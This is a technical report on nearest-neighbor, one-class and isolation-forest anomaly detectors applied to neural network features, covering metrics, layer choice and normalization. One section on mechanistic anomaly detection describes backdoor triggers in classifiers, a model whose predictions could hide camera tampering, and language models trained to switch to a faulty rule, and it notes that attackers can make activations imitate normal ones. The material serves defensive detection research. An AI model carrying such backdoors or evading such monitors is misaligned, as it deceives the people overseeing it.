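# Nearest-neighbor, one-class and isolation-based anomaly detectors on neural network features

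## What these detectors do and what they are asked to find

In statistics and machine learning, anomaly detection means finding observations that do not fit an established pattern, such as a thief's purchases among a cardholder's ordinary ones. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Anyone who builds a detector must therefore decide what normality is and how much deviation counts as considerable.

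The detectors in this report compare the numbers that a neural network computes internally for an input with those it computed for inputs known to be normal, and flag the input when the difference is large. They are needed because a classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of object will label even a page of handwriting as one of the ten. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, cite several earlier findings that networks make such predictions with high confidence, even for images that no person could recognise. Researchers call an input in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

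### Features, and why anyone would look there

A neural network is a chain of layers. It receives an input as a list of numbers (pixel values, or codes for pieces of words), each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer gives the output. A layer's features are the list of numbers it holds for one input, also called activations, a representation or an embedding. Because this list has a fixed length, it defines a point in space, and any two inputs have a distance between them. For small photographs, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses an image classifier with 512 numbers in its penultimate layer, the one just before the output. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels starts as 3,072 numbers and becomes a point in 512 dimensions at that layer.

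The network is useful because distances between raw pixels mostly reflect colour, lighting and background. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a white dog than to other cats. If cats are normal and dogs are not, a detector on pixels will get this pair wrong however carefully someone tunes it. Training a classifier adjusts its layers until the last one can separate the classes, so the later layers tend to put cats near cats whatever their colour. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that an input can deviate very little from the others in pixel space and a great deal in the space of learned features.

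Neural network features help most with what Ruff and colleagues call semantic anomalies, where the content is wrong, such as a dog among cats or a news article posted in the wrong section. They help less with low-level anomalies, such as a cut in the weave of a carpet or a typing error in a word. These already show up in the raw data, and a network that learned to name objects may have discarded them by the penultimate layer. Features keep what was useful for the network's training task, which may not include what makes an input anomalous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises this as an objection to the whole approach. A detector of this kind measures whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, not whether the input came from another source. If the network maps a new kind of object onto the same region as a known one, no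 choice of distance will separate them.

### The common recipe

Almost all of these detectors learn from normal data alone, because anomalies are rare, seldom labeled, and so varied that past examples help little in recognizing new ones. The detectors rely on what Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption, which is that most normal data fit inside a small region, while anomalies may turn up anywhere. If p(x) is the density of normal data at the point x, the anomalies are the points where p(x) ≤ τ for some small cut-off τ. Nobody knows p(x) for the features of a real network, so each detector replaces it with a quantity that can be computed.

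The procedure is the same each time, and Sun and colleagues' detector shows it in a simple form.

1. Collect a reference set, the inputs that will count as normal. Theirs is the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
2. Run the reference set through the network and record the features at a chosen layer. They take the penultimate layer and scale each list of 512 numbers to length one.
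3. Fit the detector to those features. In their case this only means storing them.
4. Give each new input an anomaly score. Theirs is the distance from its features to the 50th closest stored point.
5. Raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which they set so that a large share of normal data, typically 95%, goes through without one.

The threshold in step 5 depends on normal data alone, so the builder does not have to guess what the anomalies will be like. The method still rests on a guess about where they will be: Sun and colleagues state openly that distance-based detectors assume OOD inputs lie relatively far from the normal ones. (Their formula puts a minus sign before the distance, so that high values mean normal. Here a higher anomaly score always means more unusual.)

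The score also comes with no explanation. Ruff and colleagues note that some writers distinguish an anomaly (a dog among cats) from an outlier (a rare breed of cat) and a novelty (a new breed). Essentially the same methods find all three, and someone has to look at the flagged input to find out which it is.

What separates one detector from another is mainly steps 3 and 4, and with them the working definition of "normal":

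- For k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) distance, an input is normal if its features lie close to known examples.
- For a one-class support vector machine (SVM), it is normal if its features fall inside a boundary drawn around most of the reference set.
- For Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, it is normal if a network trained for the purpose maps it near one fixed point.
- For an isolation forest, it is normal if its features are hard to isolate, meaning that many random cuts are needed to separate them from the rest.

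Two other scores are often included for comparison. Mahalanobis distance treats a point as normal if it lies near the mean of the reference features, after scaling by their covariance (how much each feature varies and how the features vary together). The local outlier factor (LOF) treats a point as normal if its surroundings are about as crowded as those of its neighbors.

### A running example

These definitions can disagree about the same point, as a small example shows. Suppose a network's chosen layer holds only two numbers, and the builder scales the pair as a vector to length one, as Sun and colleagues do. Each input then maps to a point on the unit circle, which a single angle describes. The reference set has five points in two clusters, and the two test points are A and B.

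| Point | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 0° | (1.000, 0.000) |
| Reference 2 | 10° | (0.985, 0.174) |
| Reference 3 | 20° | (0.940, 0.342) |
| Reference 4 | 90° | (0.000, 1.000) |
| Reference 5 | 100° | (−0.174, 0.985) |
| Test point A | 15° | (0.966, 0.259) |
| Test point B | 55° | (0.574, 0.819) |

A is inside a cluster, 5 degrees from a reference point on either side. B is in the gap, 35 degrees from the nearest reference point in either direction, so a sensible detector should give B the higher score. The case is informative because B lies between the normal points rather than beyond them. The plain average of the five reference points is about (0.550, 0.500), which is 0.32 from B and 0.48 from A, so a detector that measured only distance to the average would wrongly give A the higher score.

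### Grading a detector: AUROC and FPR95

To evaluate a detector, researchers run it on a mixture of normal inputs and known anomalies and measure how well its scores separate the two. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for this. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warns about this problem.

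The usual summary of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and two anomalies score 4 and 6. That gives eight pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. The anomaly scores higher in seven of them (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

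AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working detector uses only one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Lower is better. For example, if twenty normal inputs score 1 through 20, a threshold between 19 and 20 accepts nineteen of them, or 95%. If fourteen of twenty OOD inputs score above 20 and the other six score 5.5, 10.5, 12.5, 14.5, 16.5 and 18.5, the detector wrongly accepts those six, so FPR95 is 6/20, or 30%. The AUROC for the same scores is about 0.89, and someone who read only that figure might not expect the detector to miss nearly a third of the OOD inputs.

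The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class is called positive. Liang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues call in-distribution inputs positive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite that supports 40 detection methods, treat OOD inputs as the positive class. Read literally, the false positive rate is then the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, catching nineteen of the twenty OOD inputs requires a threshold just below 10.5, which also flags the ten normal inputs from 11 to 20. FPR95 becomes 50%, although the scores are the same. AUROC doesn't depend on which class is positive, which is one reason to prefer it when comparing results across papers. The rest of this report uses FPR95 in the first sense, where false positives are OOD inputs wrongly accepted.

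### Near and far

Both numbers also depend on which anomalies the tester picked. *OpenOOD* (2022), the suite's first edition, sorts OOD data into two groups. Near-OOD data differ from the training data only in what they depict, while far-OOD data also differ obviously in visual style. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a handwritten digit is far-OOD, while a photograph of an apple from CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because both CIFAR collections come from the same larger pool of images and only the subject is new.

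The sorting is less principled for ImageNet-1K because, with a thousand classes, it is hard to say which new subjects are close in meaning to the known ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. This is a reasonable way to build a graded test, but poor near-OOD results on ImageNet are partly a product of it. For kNN distance, they report an AUROC of 0.71 on near-OOD data and 0.90 on far-OOD data with ImageNet-1K as the normal set, against 0.91 and 0.93 with CIFAR-10. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same groups, including the difficulty-based split for ImageNet.

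Benchmark designers also choose which departures matter. A blurred photograph of a dog is unusual, but Zhang and colleagues count it as in-distribution if "dog" is among the known classes, because the classifier ought to recognise it anyway. They also had to remove 1,203 images from one of their near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 because the images overlapped with CIFAR's own content. Leaving them in would have penalised detectors for correctly treating them as normal.

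### New inputs and new computations

All of this concerns novel inputs, which are unlike those in the reference set. One might also want a detector to find novel computations, where the network reaches an output through an internal process that did not produce its outputs on the reference set, whether or not the input looks new.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates the difference between a novel input and a novel computation with a classifier that outputs "airplane". The classifier normally gives this answer because the picture has the features of an airplane, but an attacker has tampered with its training so that a small checkerboard pattern also produces it. Such a hidden rule is called a backdoor, and the pattern that sets it off is the trigger. A photograph of an airplane in a paint scheme that no reference image contains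 is a novel input, but the computation is the usual one if the network still relies on the wings and fuselage. When the checkerboard produces the answer, the network reaches the same output through a novel computation.

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to catch novel computations in a model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, set out the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with the example of a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has internally represented.) The model may predict that a diamond will stay on screen because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted footage is identical and may be accurate in both cases, so checking it against what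 the cameras later record would not expose the theft. ARC also states that a model may process an outlying input in the normal way, or an innocuous-looking one abnormally.

A backdoor trigger leaves a visible mark on the input, which makes the airplane case easier than it might be. Some of ARC's other examples have no such mark. In one, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may have produced the error because it lacks the answer, or because it represents the character as ignorant or dishonest, and the story is ordinary text in either case.

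The same method applies to this task with little change. The reference set, usually called the trusted set in this literature, consists of inputs on which the network is known to behave normally. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt named one sort of character and to follow a faulty rule when it named another. They fitted detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and LOF, to features from easy questions in the correct mode, scored harder questions in both modes, and computed the AUROC.

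The underlying assumption does change. Johnston and colleagues hypothesize that anomalous examples produce network behavior that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behavior. The corresponding assumption for novel inputs is supported by a long record of benchmark results, but it is much less secure for novel computations. Keenan and colleagues object that an attacker can craft inputs that trigger harmful behavior while the activations imitate normal ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a mechanism resides in the network's parameters, whereas current methods for decomposing activations identify only which internal features are active.

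## Choosing and preparing the network's features

Preparing the features often matters more than choosing the detector. Sun and colleagues lowered the FPR95 of one kNN detector by 61 points by scaling each feature vector to length one. The builder has to pick a network, a layer and, for a language model, a position in the text, then decide whether to rescale the vectors and whether to reduce their number of dimensions.

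### Which network

The features can come from the monitored model or from a separate encoder, a network trained on other data and used only to turn inputs into vectors. A common encoder for images is DINOv2, which Meta trained on a large collection of unlabeled photographs.

For novel inputs both sources work, but they fail in opposite places. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, compared them on image collections that each cover a single domain, such as colon tissue, satellite photographs or playing cards. They trained networks on two thirds of the classes in a collection, then tested detectors on the remaining third and on images from other domains, such as handwritten digits. These are the average AUROCs for kNN distance over ten collections:

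| Source of the features | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 as Meta released it | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2 after further training on the collection | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, after the same | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Released DINOv2 as a first filter, then the ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The untouched encoder almost always distinguishes a digit from a tissue slide, but it is poor at detecting tissue types the classifier wasn't trained on. The filter in the last row combines the strengths of both networks. But it did badly on an eleventh collection, of rocks, because a few odd reference images, such as one of a marble countertop, raised its threshold so high that most foreign images passed.

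To detect novel computations, the builder has to use features from the monitored model, because a separate encoder computes its features from the input alone. Suppose two classifiers receive the same photograph of a truck with a small checkerboard in the corner, and only one has a backdoor that makes it output "airplane" when the checkerboard is present. A separate encoder such as DINOv2 produces the same features in both cases, so the anomaly score is also the same. The score may be high because the checkerboard looks odd, but it doesn't depend on whether the classifier used the checkerboard.

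One drawback of the monitored model's own features is that they change from one training run to the next. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained 50 copies of one classifier on simulated radar images with added noise, varying only the random starting weights. They examined four copies closely, giving each a kNN detector with a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal inputs. On the same images without the noise, one copy's detector flagged 48% and another's flagged 92%, although the copies still classified these images well. On real radar images taken from a steeper angle, the copy whose detector flagged the most images was also the most accurate of the four. A builder should therefore refit the detector after every retraining, and should not treat a flag as a prediction that the model is wrong.

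### What training discards

Handwritten digits look nothing like satellite photographs, yet many of the detectors that Yang and colleagues ran on satellite classifiers found digits and other foreign images no easier to catch than unfamiliar kinds of land use. They attribute this to feature collapse, in which training discards differences that the task does not need. Split an input into x_y, the part that determines its class, and x_d, the part that reveals its domain, and let z be the features. If every training image is a satellite photograph, x_d never varies and cannot help to separate the classes. Yang and colleagues prove that a representation that keeps everything relevant to the class, and as little else as possible, satisfies

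I(x_d; z) = 0,

where I is mutual information. Knowing the features then gives no help at all in guessing the domain.

For example, suppose each input is a pair (shape, tint) and every training input has tint 0. A network that has learned z = shape maps the training input (0.7, 0) and a new input (0.7, 5) to the same point. The new input is far outside the training data, but its distance to the nearest reference features is zero.

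Real networks do not compress this far, since an AUROC of 0.91 on other domains is well above chance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure the mutual information directly. A low AUROC may also mean that the features contain the information but the detector fails to use it, which researchers can check by training a linear classifier on the same features.

The training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, also shapes the features. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which is lower when the network assigns a higher probability to the correct class. Supervised contrastive training pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. In Sun and colleagues' plots, it gave tighter, better separated clusters than cross-entropy. The average FPR95 of kNN distance also fell, from 29% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 55% to 38%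 on ImageNet. Longer training may account for part of the CIFAR-10 gain, since the contrastive network trained for 500 passes over the data and the other for 100. On ImageNet, FPR95 for images of textures rose from 11% to 16%.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a similar gap among 44 public ImageNet models. With kNN distance, a contrastively trained ResNet-50 had an average FPR95 of 47%, compared with 68% for an ordinary one. A much larger model with broader pretraining reached 26%, so the contrastive loss is only one way to get good features. Contrastive training also does not fix feature collapse. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a contrastively trained ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.88 on other domains, below the ordinary one's 0.91, though the ordinary one had an advantage because it started from pretrained weights.

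### Which layer

Contrastive training adds a small network, the projection head, after the penultimate layer. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet model, this head reduces 2,048 numbers to 128. Penultimate features gave a lower FPR95 than the head's output on all four OOD test sets, probably because the head discards more information.

Later work on images mostly agrees that late layers are the safest single choice. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in seven families of pretrained image models and found that most did best at the final layer. DINOv2 was a partial exception, with a reduced FPR95 at its third layer. The method favors late layers because it passes each layer's features through the model's final head, which was trained only on the last layer's features, and scores the confidence of the output. A distance computed within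 each layer could rank the layers differently.

Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, used nearest-neighbor distances to find unexpected objects in pictures of roads. For two convolutional networks, the features after the third of four stages worked best. For two transformers, they chose the last layer but took vectors from inside its attention mechanism, the part that compares patches of the image. The choice of vector within the layer mattered, since these vectors beat the layer's ordinary output by about 20% in one model and 55% in the other.

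The best depth also depends on the anomaly. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measured the AUROC at each layer of a small ResNet. Early layers, which respond to edges and local texture, looked promising for covariate shift, where the objects are familiar but their appearance has changed. Different OOD sets peaked at different layers, and the best results came from an oracle that used the correct answers to choose the layer.

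For language models, an intermediate layer seems to be a better choice than the penultimate one. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) trained small classifiers on the features of each layer to recognize false statements in a model's output. The best layer was consistently an intermediate one, probably because the last layers specialize in choosing the next word. Its exact position varied a good deal between models and datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the layer separately for each task by testing all 32 layers of a model and taking the earliest one with the highest cross-validated AUROC.

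Both papers used labeled examples of the target behavior, which the builder of an anomaly detector usually lacks. One alternative is to collect a few stand-in anomalies and choose the layer that separates them best, but this risks tuning the detector to the stand-ins. Another is to choose the layer by a property that can be measured without labels, such as intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* tracks intrinsic dimension across layers and reports a first peak in the intermediate layers and another, often higher, near the output. That work uses only trained classifiers, so it doesn't test whether such a peak also marks a good layer for kNN distance or an isolation forest.

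### Which position in the text

An image classifier produces one penultimate-layer vector per image. A language model produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so a prompt of 200 tokens gives 200 vectors per layer. The builder can average them, keep one, or score each of them.

Averaging features over tokens, or mean pooling, suits properties that run through a whole text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chooses its layer on mean-pooled features. However, averaging dilutes an anomaly that affects only a few tokens. If an anomaly moves one token's features by a distance of 10, the average over 200 tokens moves by 10/200 = 0.05. That shift is too small for any detector to pick up when the averages of ordinary prompts differ from each other by about 1.

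Using the last token avoids this, because in most language models its features can reflect all the earlier tokens. But they also depend heavily on which token it is, so a prompt that ends in a question mark may look anomalous among prompts that end in full stops. Ending every prompt with the same words removes that difference. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* reports that performance depends critically on the token position, and that adding a truncation strategy to its layer selection improved performance further.

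Scoring every vector is common practice for images. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) stores the DINOv2 vectors of all patches from a few normal images, then measures how far each patch of a new image is from the closest stored one. The same method on text would show where the anomaly is, but it would also make false alarms more likely. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of normal 200-token prompts would contain at least one false flag.

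### Whether to scale each vector to length one

The length, or norm, of a feature vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two vectors of lengths a and b with an angle θ between them, the squared Euclidean distance is

‖u − v‖² = a² + b² − 2ab cos θ.

Long vectors can be far apart in Euclidean distance even when they point in similar directions. Sun and colleagues observed that normal inputs had longer feature vectors than OOD inputs, which made the distances between normal inputs large. Suppose a normal input and its nearest reference vector both have length 20, and the cosine between them is 0.5. The distance between them is 20. An OOD input of length 8 that has a cosine of 0.3 with its nearest reference vector, also of length 20, is √368 ≈ 19.2 away, so the detector ranks the normal input as more unusual. If all vectors are scaled to length one, the distances become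 1.00 and 1.18, and the detector correctly ranks the OOD input as more unusual.

The 61-point improvement comes from the contrastively trained ImageNet model and is probably near the top of the range. Contrastive losses of this kind compare vectors by their angle, so they don't control the vectors' lengths. Müller and Hein's results for Mahalanobis distance are consistent with this explanation. Scaling helped 41 of their 44 models. It lowered FPR95 from 43% to 35% on average over all 44, but from 96% to 45% for the contrastively trained ResNet-50.

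Sun and colleagues' explanation applies to fewer models than their advice does. Müller and Hein show that in ordinary pretrained models, OOD inputs can have longer feature vectors than normal inputs. They attribute the problem to variation in length among normal inputs. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, as Mahalanobis distance assumes, nearly all of them would have a length close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. In many models the lengths vary far more than that, both within and between classes. Two of the three models that scaling did not help came from a training recipe whose feature lengths were already well behaved. A histogram of lengths for each class is therefore a quick check before fitting anything.

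Without scaling, a Mahalanobis detector can also accept obviously abnormal images as normal. Plain black or single-color images cause little activity in a network and so produce short feature vectors. In the affected models, short vectors received low anomaly scores whatever the image showed. A detector on one such model had an FPR95 of 10% or more on ten of 17 kinds of synthetic image. After scaling, its FPR95 was below 10% on all 17.

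The advice also applies to DINOv2. *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2025) found on medical images that scaled features generally gave better results than unscaled ones, and that cosine distance did best in most experiments. For kNN, Euclidean distance on features scaled to length one ranks neighbors exactly as cosine distance does, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ for such vectors.

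Scaling feature vectors to unit length removes information about how strongly the network responded. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) become the same point, so a detector can't distinguish a normal pattern from an anomaly that only amplifies or dampens it. Since the original length is a single number, a builder can record it separately and monitor it as a second score.

Scaling features to unit length also doesn't help when a few entries are much larger than the rest. *DINOv3* (2025), the report on DINOv2's successor, describes outlier dimensions like this, with high values across all images. Suppose that one entry is always 50 and the other 1,023 are unrelated between inputs, with typical size 1. The constant entry cancels in an ordinary Euclidean distance. After scaling, it accounts for about 71% of every squared length, so any two inputs have a cosine of about 0.71, and typical distances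 are 0.76 instead of the 1.41 they would be without it. *DINOv3* recommends applying the model's own final normalization to last-layer features. For features from earlier layers, it recommends batch normalization (which rescales each entry by its mean and spread over many inputs) or principal component analysis. Subtracting the reference mean before scaling also removes a constant entry.

### Whether to reduce the number of dimensions

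Distances become less informative as dimensions are added, an effect known as distance concentration. Take two random points whose d coordinates are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Their squared distance has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d), so its relative spread is

√(8d) / 2d = √(2/d).

If the d features are independent standard Gaussians, the squared distance between two points has a standard deviation of √(2/d) times its mean. This ratio falls from 100% for d = 2 to 6% for d = 512. With 512 features, almost all pairs of points are between 30 and 34 apart, so a point's nearest neighbor is hardly closer than its farthest.

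Distances between network features concentrate less severely because the features' entries are far from independent. Galesso and colleagues checked their kNN distances and found that they did not collapse onto a single value. They then trained versions of two networks, both with a default feature vector of 384 numbers, using vectors of different sizes. Shorter vectors improved detection considerably for the convolutional network, while the transformer did best at its default size. Concentration can evidently harm detection, but vector length alone does not predict how much.

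High dimensions also produce hubs, reference points that are among the nearest neighbors of very many other points. In the 512-dimensional example, a typical point is √512 ≈ 22.6 from the mean but 32 from another typical point. A reference point at the mean would therefore be the nearest neighbor of nearly every point, including anomalies, which would then get low scores. Points closer to the mean than average have the same effect to a lesser degree. Hubs can be found by listing the k nearest neighbors of every reference point and counting how many lists each point appears on. The average count is exactly k, so points with counts many times higher are hubs. Subtracting the mean and then scaling to length one weakens hubs, because it puts all points at the same distance from the old mean. A larger k in the kNN score also helps, since a single hub can no longer determine the score.

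The usual way to shorten feature vectors is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the reference features vary most. This is risky for anomaly detection because PCA can discard the directions in which anomalies stand out. Suppose that normal features have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. An anomaly shifted by 2 along the second direction is 20 standard deviations from the mean, but PCA down to one dimension removes that direction. It is safer to keep the full vector as a baseline and shorten it only if doing so improves detection of some held-out anomalies.

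| Choice | What each option favors | How a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Monitored model: its own processing, new classes in its domain. Separate encoder: foreign kinds of input | Monitored model: obviously foreign inputs score low. Encoder: scores stay the same when the model changes |
| Layer | Early: changes in appearance. Late: changes in content. Middle: often best in language models | One type of anomaly scores near chance while a neighboring layer separates it |
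| Position | Mean: traits of the whole text. Last token: the state before the answer. Every token: local anomalies | Mean: detection falls as texts get longer. Last token: scores follow the final word. Every token: long texts trigger most alarms |
| Length | Scaled: direction. Unscaled: direction and strength | Unscaled: scores follow vector length, and blank inputs pass. Scaled: amplified patterns pass |
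| Dimensions | Full: rare directions. Reduced: clearer distances, faster search | Full: nearest and farthest distances almost equal, a few hubs. Reduced: anomalies vanish that the full vector caught |

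## Scoring by distance to the nearest known examples

Once the builder has stored the reference features, kNN scoring needs no further training.

### The algorithm

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the stored feature vectors, each with m entries and scaled to length one. Sun and colleagues score a new input x as follows.

1. Run x through the network, read its features φ(x), and scale them to length one: z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖.
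2. Compute the Euclidean distance from z to every stored vector.
3. Sort the n distances from smallest to largest and take the k-th, r_k(z). This is the anomaly score.
4. Raise an alarm if r_k(z) is above the threshold.

In the running example, A sits at 15° and B at 55°, with reference points at 0°, 10°, 20°, 90° and 100°. Two points on the unit circle separated by an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, which gives these sorted distances:

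| Test point | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.261 | 1.218 | 1.351 |
| B | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.923 |

With k = 2, A scores 0.087 and B scores 0.601, so the detector correctly ranks B, the point in the gap, as more unusual.

Some papers average the k smallest distances instead of taking the k-th, as *Catalyst* (2026) does for its kNN baseline. In the running example, the two versions agree at k = 2 because each test point's two nearest neighbors are equally close. Sun and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well on ImageNet. But the average is never larger than the k-th distance, so a threshold set for one version does not carry over to the other.

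The neighbors can also help a person check an alarm. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied the method to sound classifiers and noted that a human operator can listen to the k closest training clips. Isolation forests and one-class SVMs do not produce such a list of examples.

### Why distance stands in for density

Anomalies are points where the density of normal data is low, and r_k gives an estimate of that density. Draw a ball around z that is just large enough to contain k reference points. It holds a share k/n of the reference set. Vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, so for small r_k the ball covers an area of about c · r_k^(m−1), where c is a constant. Dividing the share by the area gives the estimate in Sun and colleagues' proof:

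p̂(z) = k / (c · n · r_k(z)^(m−1)).

On a circle, m = 2 and c = 2, because the ball covers an arc that extends about r_k to either side. The estimated density is 2 / (2 × 5 × 0.087) ≈ 2.3 at A and 2 / (2 × 5 × 0.601) ≈ 0.33 at B.

The estimate falls whenever r_k grows, so a threshold on distance flags the same inputs as a threshold on estimated density. Distance is more practical because, with 512 features, the exponent is 511, and a 1% increase in distance makes the estimated density about 160 times lower. The order of such estimates may be useful, but they should not be read as probabilities.

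### Choosing k

If k is too large, the detector can rank points incorrectly. In the table of distances, A's cluster has only three reference points, so at k = 4 A's score jumps to 1.218, the distance to the other cluster. B scores only 0.765, so the detector wrongly ranks A as more anomalous than B. As a rule, k should not exceed the number of reference points in the smallest group that the builder wants to treat as normal.

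If k is too small, a few anomalies in the reference set can hide similar ones at test time. Suppose the reference set accidentally includes five anomalous images with nearly identical features. Another image of the same kind then has five very close neighbors and gets a low score for any k up to 5. At k = 6, the score depends on the distance to a normal example, so it rises.

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These choices follow no simple rule. They equal 0.1%, 0.4% and about 0.08% of the reference sets, or 1%, 40% and most of a single class. Bukhsh and Saeed used k = 5 for a network that recognizes spoken keywords and k = 100 for one that recognizes coughs, sneezes and other human sounds. Anyone building a detector therefore has to test several values of k on the features they are using.

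Such a test needs some anomalies. Sun and colleagues cite the validation method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, which relies on artificial ones. Some are images of pure random noise. The others are damaged normal images:

- the average of two pictures, pixel by pixel
- a picture cut into 16 patches and shuffled
- a picture with speckle noise, shifted color channels or inverted colors

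Sun and colleagues do not say which of these they used. They describe the detector as independent of OOD data, which is true of the threshold but not quite of k, which they chose with the help of artificial outliers.

Choosing k with artificial outliers probably did little harm. On ImageNet, the k chosen in validation was also the best on the real OOD test sets. Artificial outliers can cause overfitting in other uses. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on noise-distorted images as examples of outliers, it memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of anomaly. Choosing among ten values of k leaves much less room for this kind of overfitting. A more likely problem is that the artificial outliers are too easy to detect. If every candidate k separates them almost perfectly, the results can't be used to tell which k would work best for near-OOD inputs.

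### How much of the reference set to keep

A kNN detector has to store its reference set, so the memory it needs grows with the number of vectors. At four bytes per number, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 vectors of 512 entries take up about 100 megabytes. The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images, and storing the 2,048 features that Sun and colleagues' network gives for each takes about 10.5 gigabytes. An exact search compares every new input with all of these vectors, which means comparing about 2.6 billion pairs of numbers. Scoring every token of a text multiplies both the memory and the computation. Ten thousand prompts of 200 tokens, with 4,096 features per token, would fill about 33 gigabytes for a single layer.

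Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors, about 13 images per class, and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. The average FPR95 rose from 38.5% to 39.2% for their contrastively trained network and fell from 54.7% to 54.3% for the ordinary network.

Little changed because the density formula contains k and n only as the ratio k/n, which is the same for 1,000 out of 1.28 million as for 10 out of 12,800. Both versions estimate the radius of a ball that holds about 0.08% of normal data. The smaller sample gives a noisier estimate, because a count of 10 typically fluctuates by 1/√10, or 32%, and a count of 1,000 by 3%. But the score is a distance, which is much less noisy than the count. If the features vary in about 20 independent directions, the distance depends on the twentieth root of the count, so a 32% error in the count shifts the distance by less than 2%.

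Keeping k proportional to the size of the reference set also limits subsampling, because k cannot go below 1. A detector that needs k = 50 on the full set can shrink it to no less than 2% of its original size, and one that works best at k = 5 to no less than 20%. The 1% sample was possible on ImageNet because k was large.

With a modern search library, searching even the full reference set is fast enough for many uses. Sun and colleagues used the open-source library Faiss. Processing one ImageNet picture took 10.5 milliseconds with the full set and 7.0 with the 1% sample. Detectors that use only the network's output also took 7.0 milliseconds, so searching the small sample added almost no time. Mahalanobis distance took 28 milliseconds on the same network, although it stores far less data. Approximate search can search billions of vectors in milliseconds, but it may occasionally miss a true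 neighbor.

### What the method assumes

Sun and colleagues list freedom from distributional assumptions as the first advantage of kNN distance. As a statement about normal data, this is fair. Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and a kNN detector works with clusters of any shape. When they applied a standard test of normality to their own features, every class failed it at the 5% level. (With thousands of points per class, such a test also rejects small departures that might not hurt a detector.)

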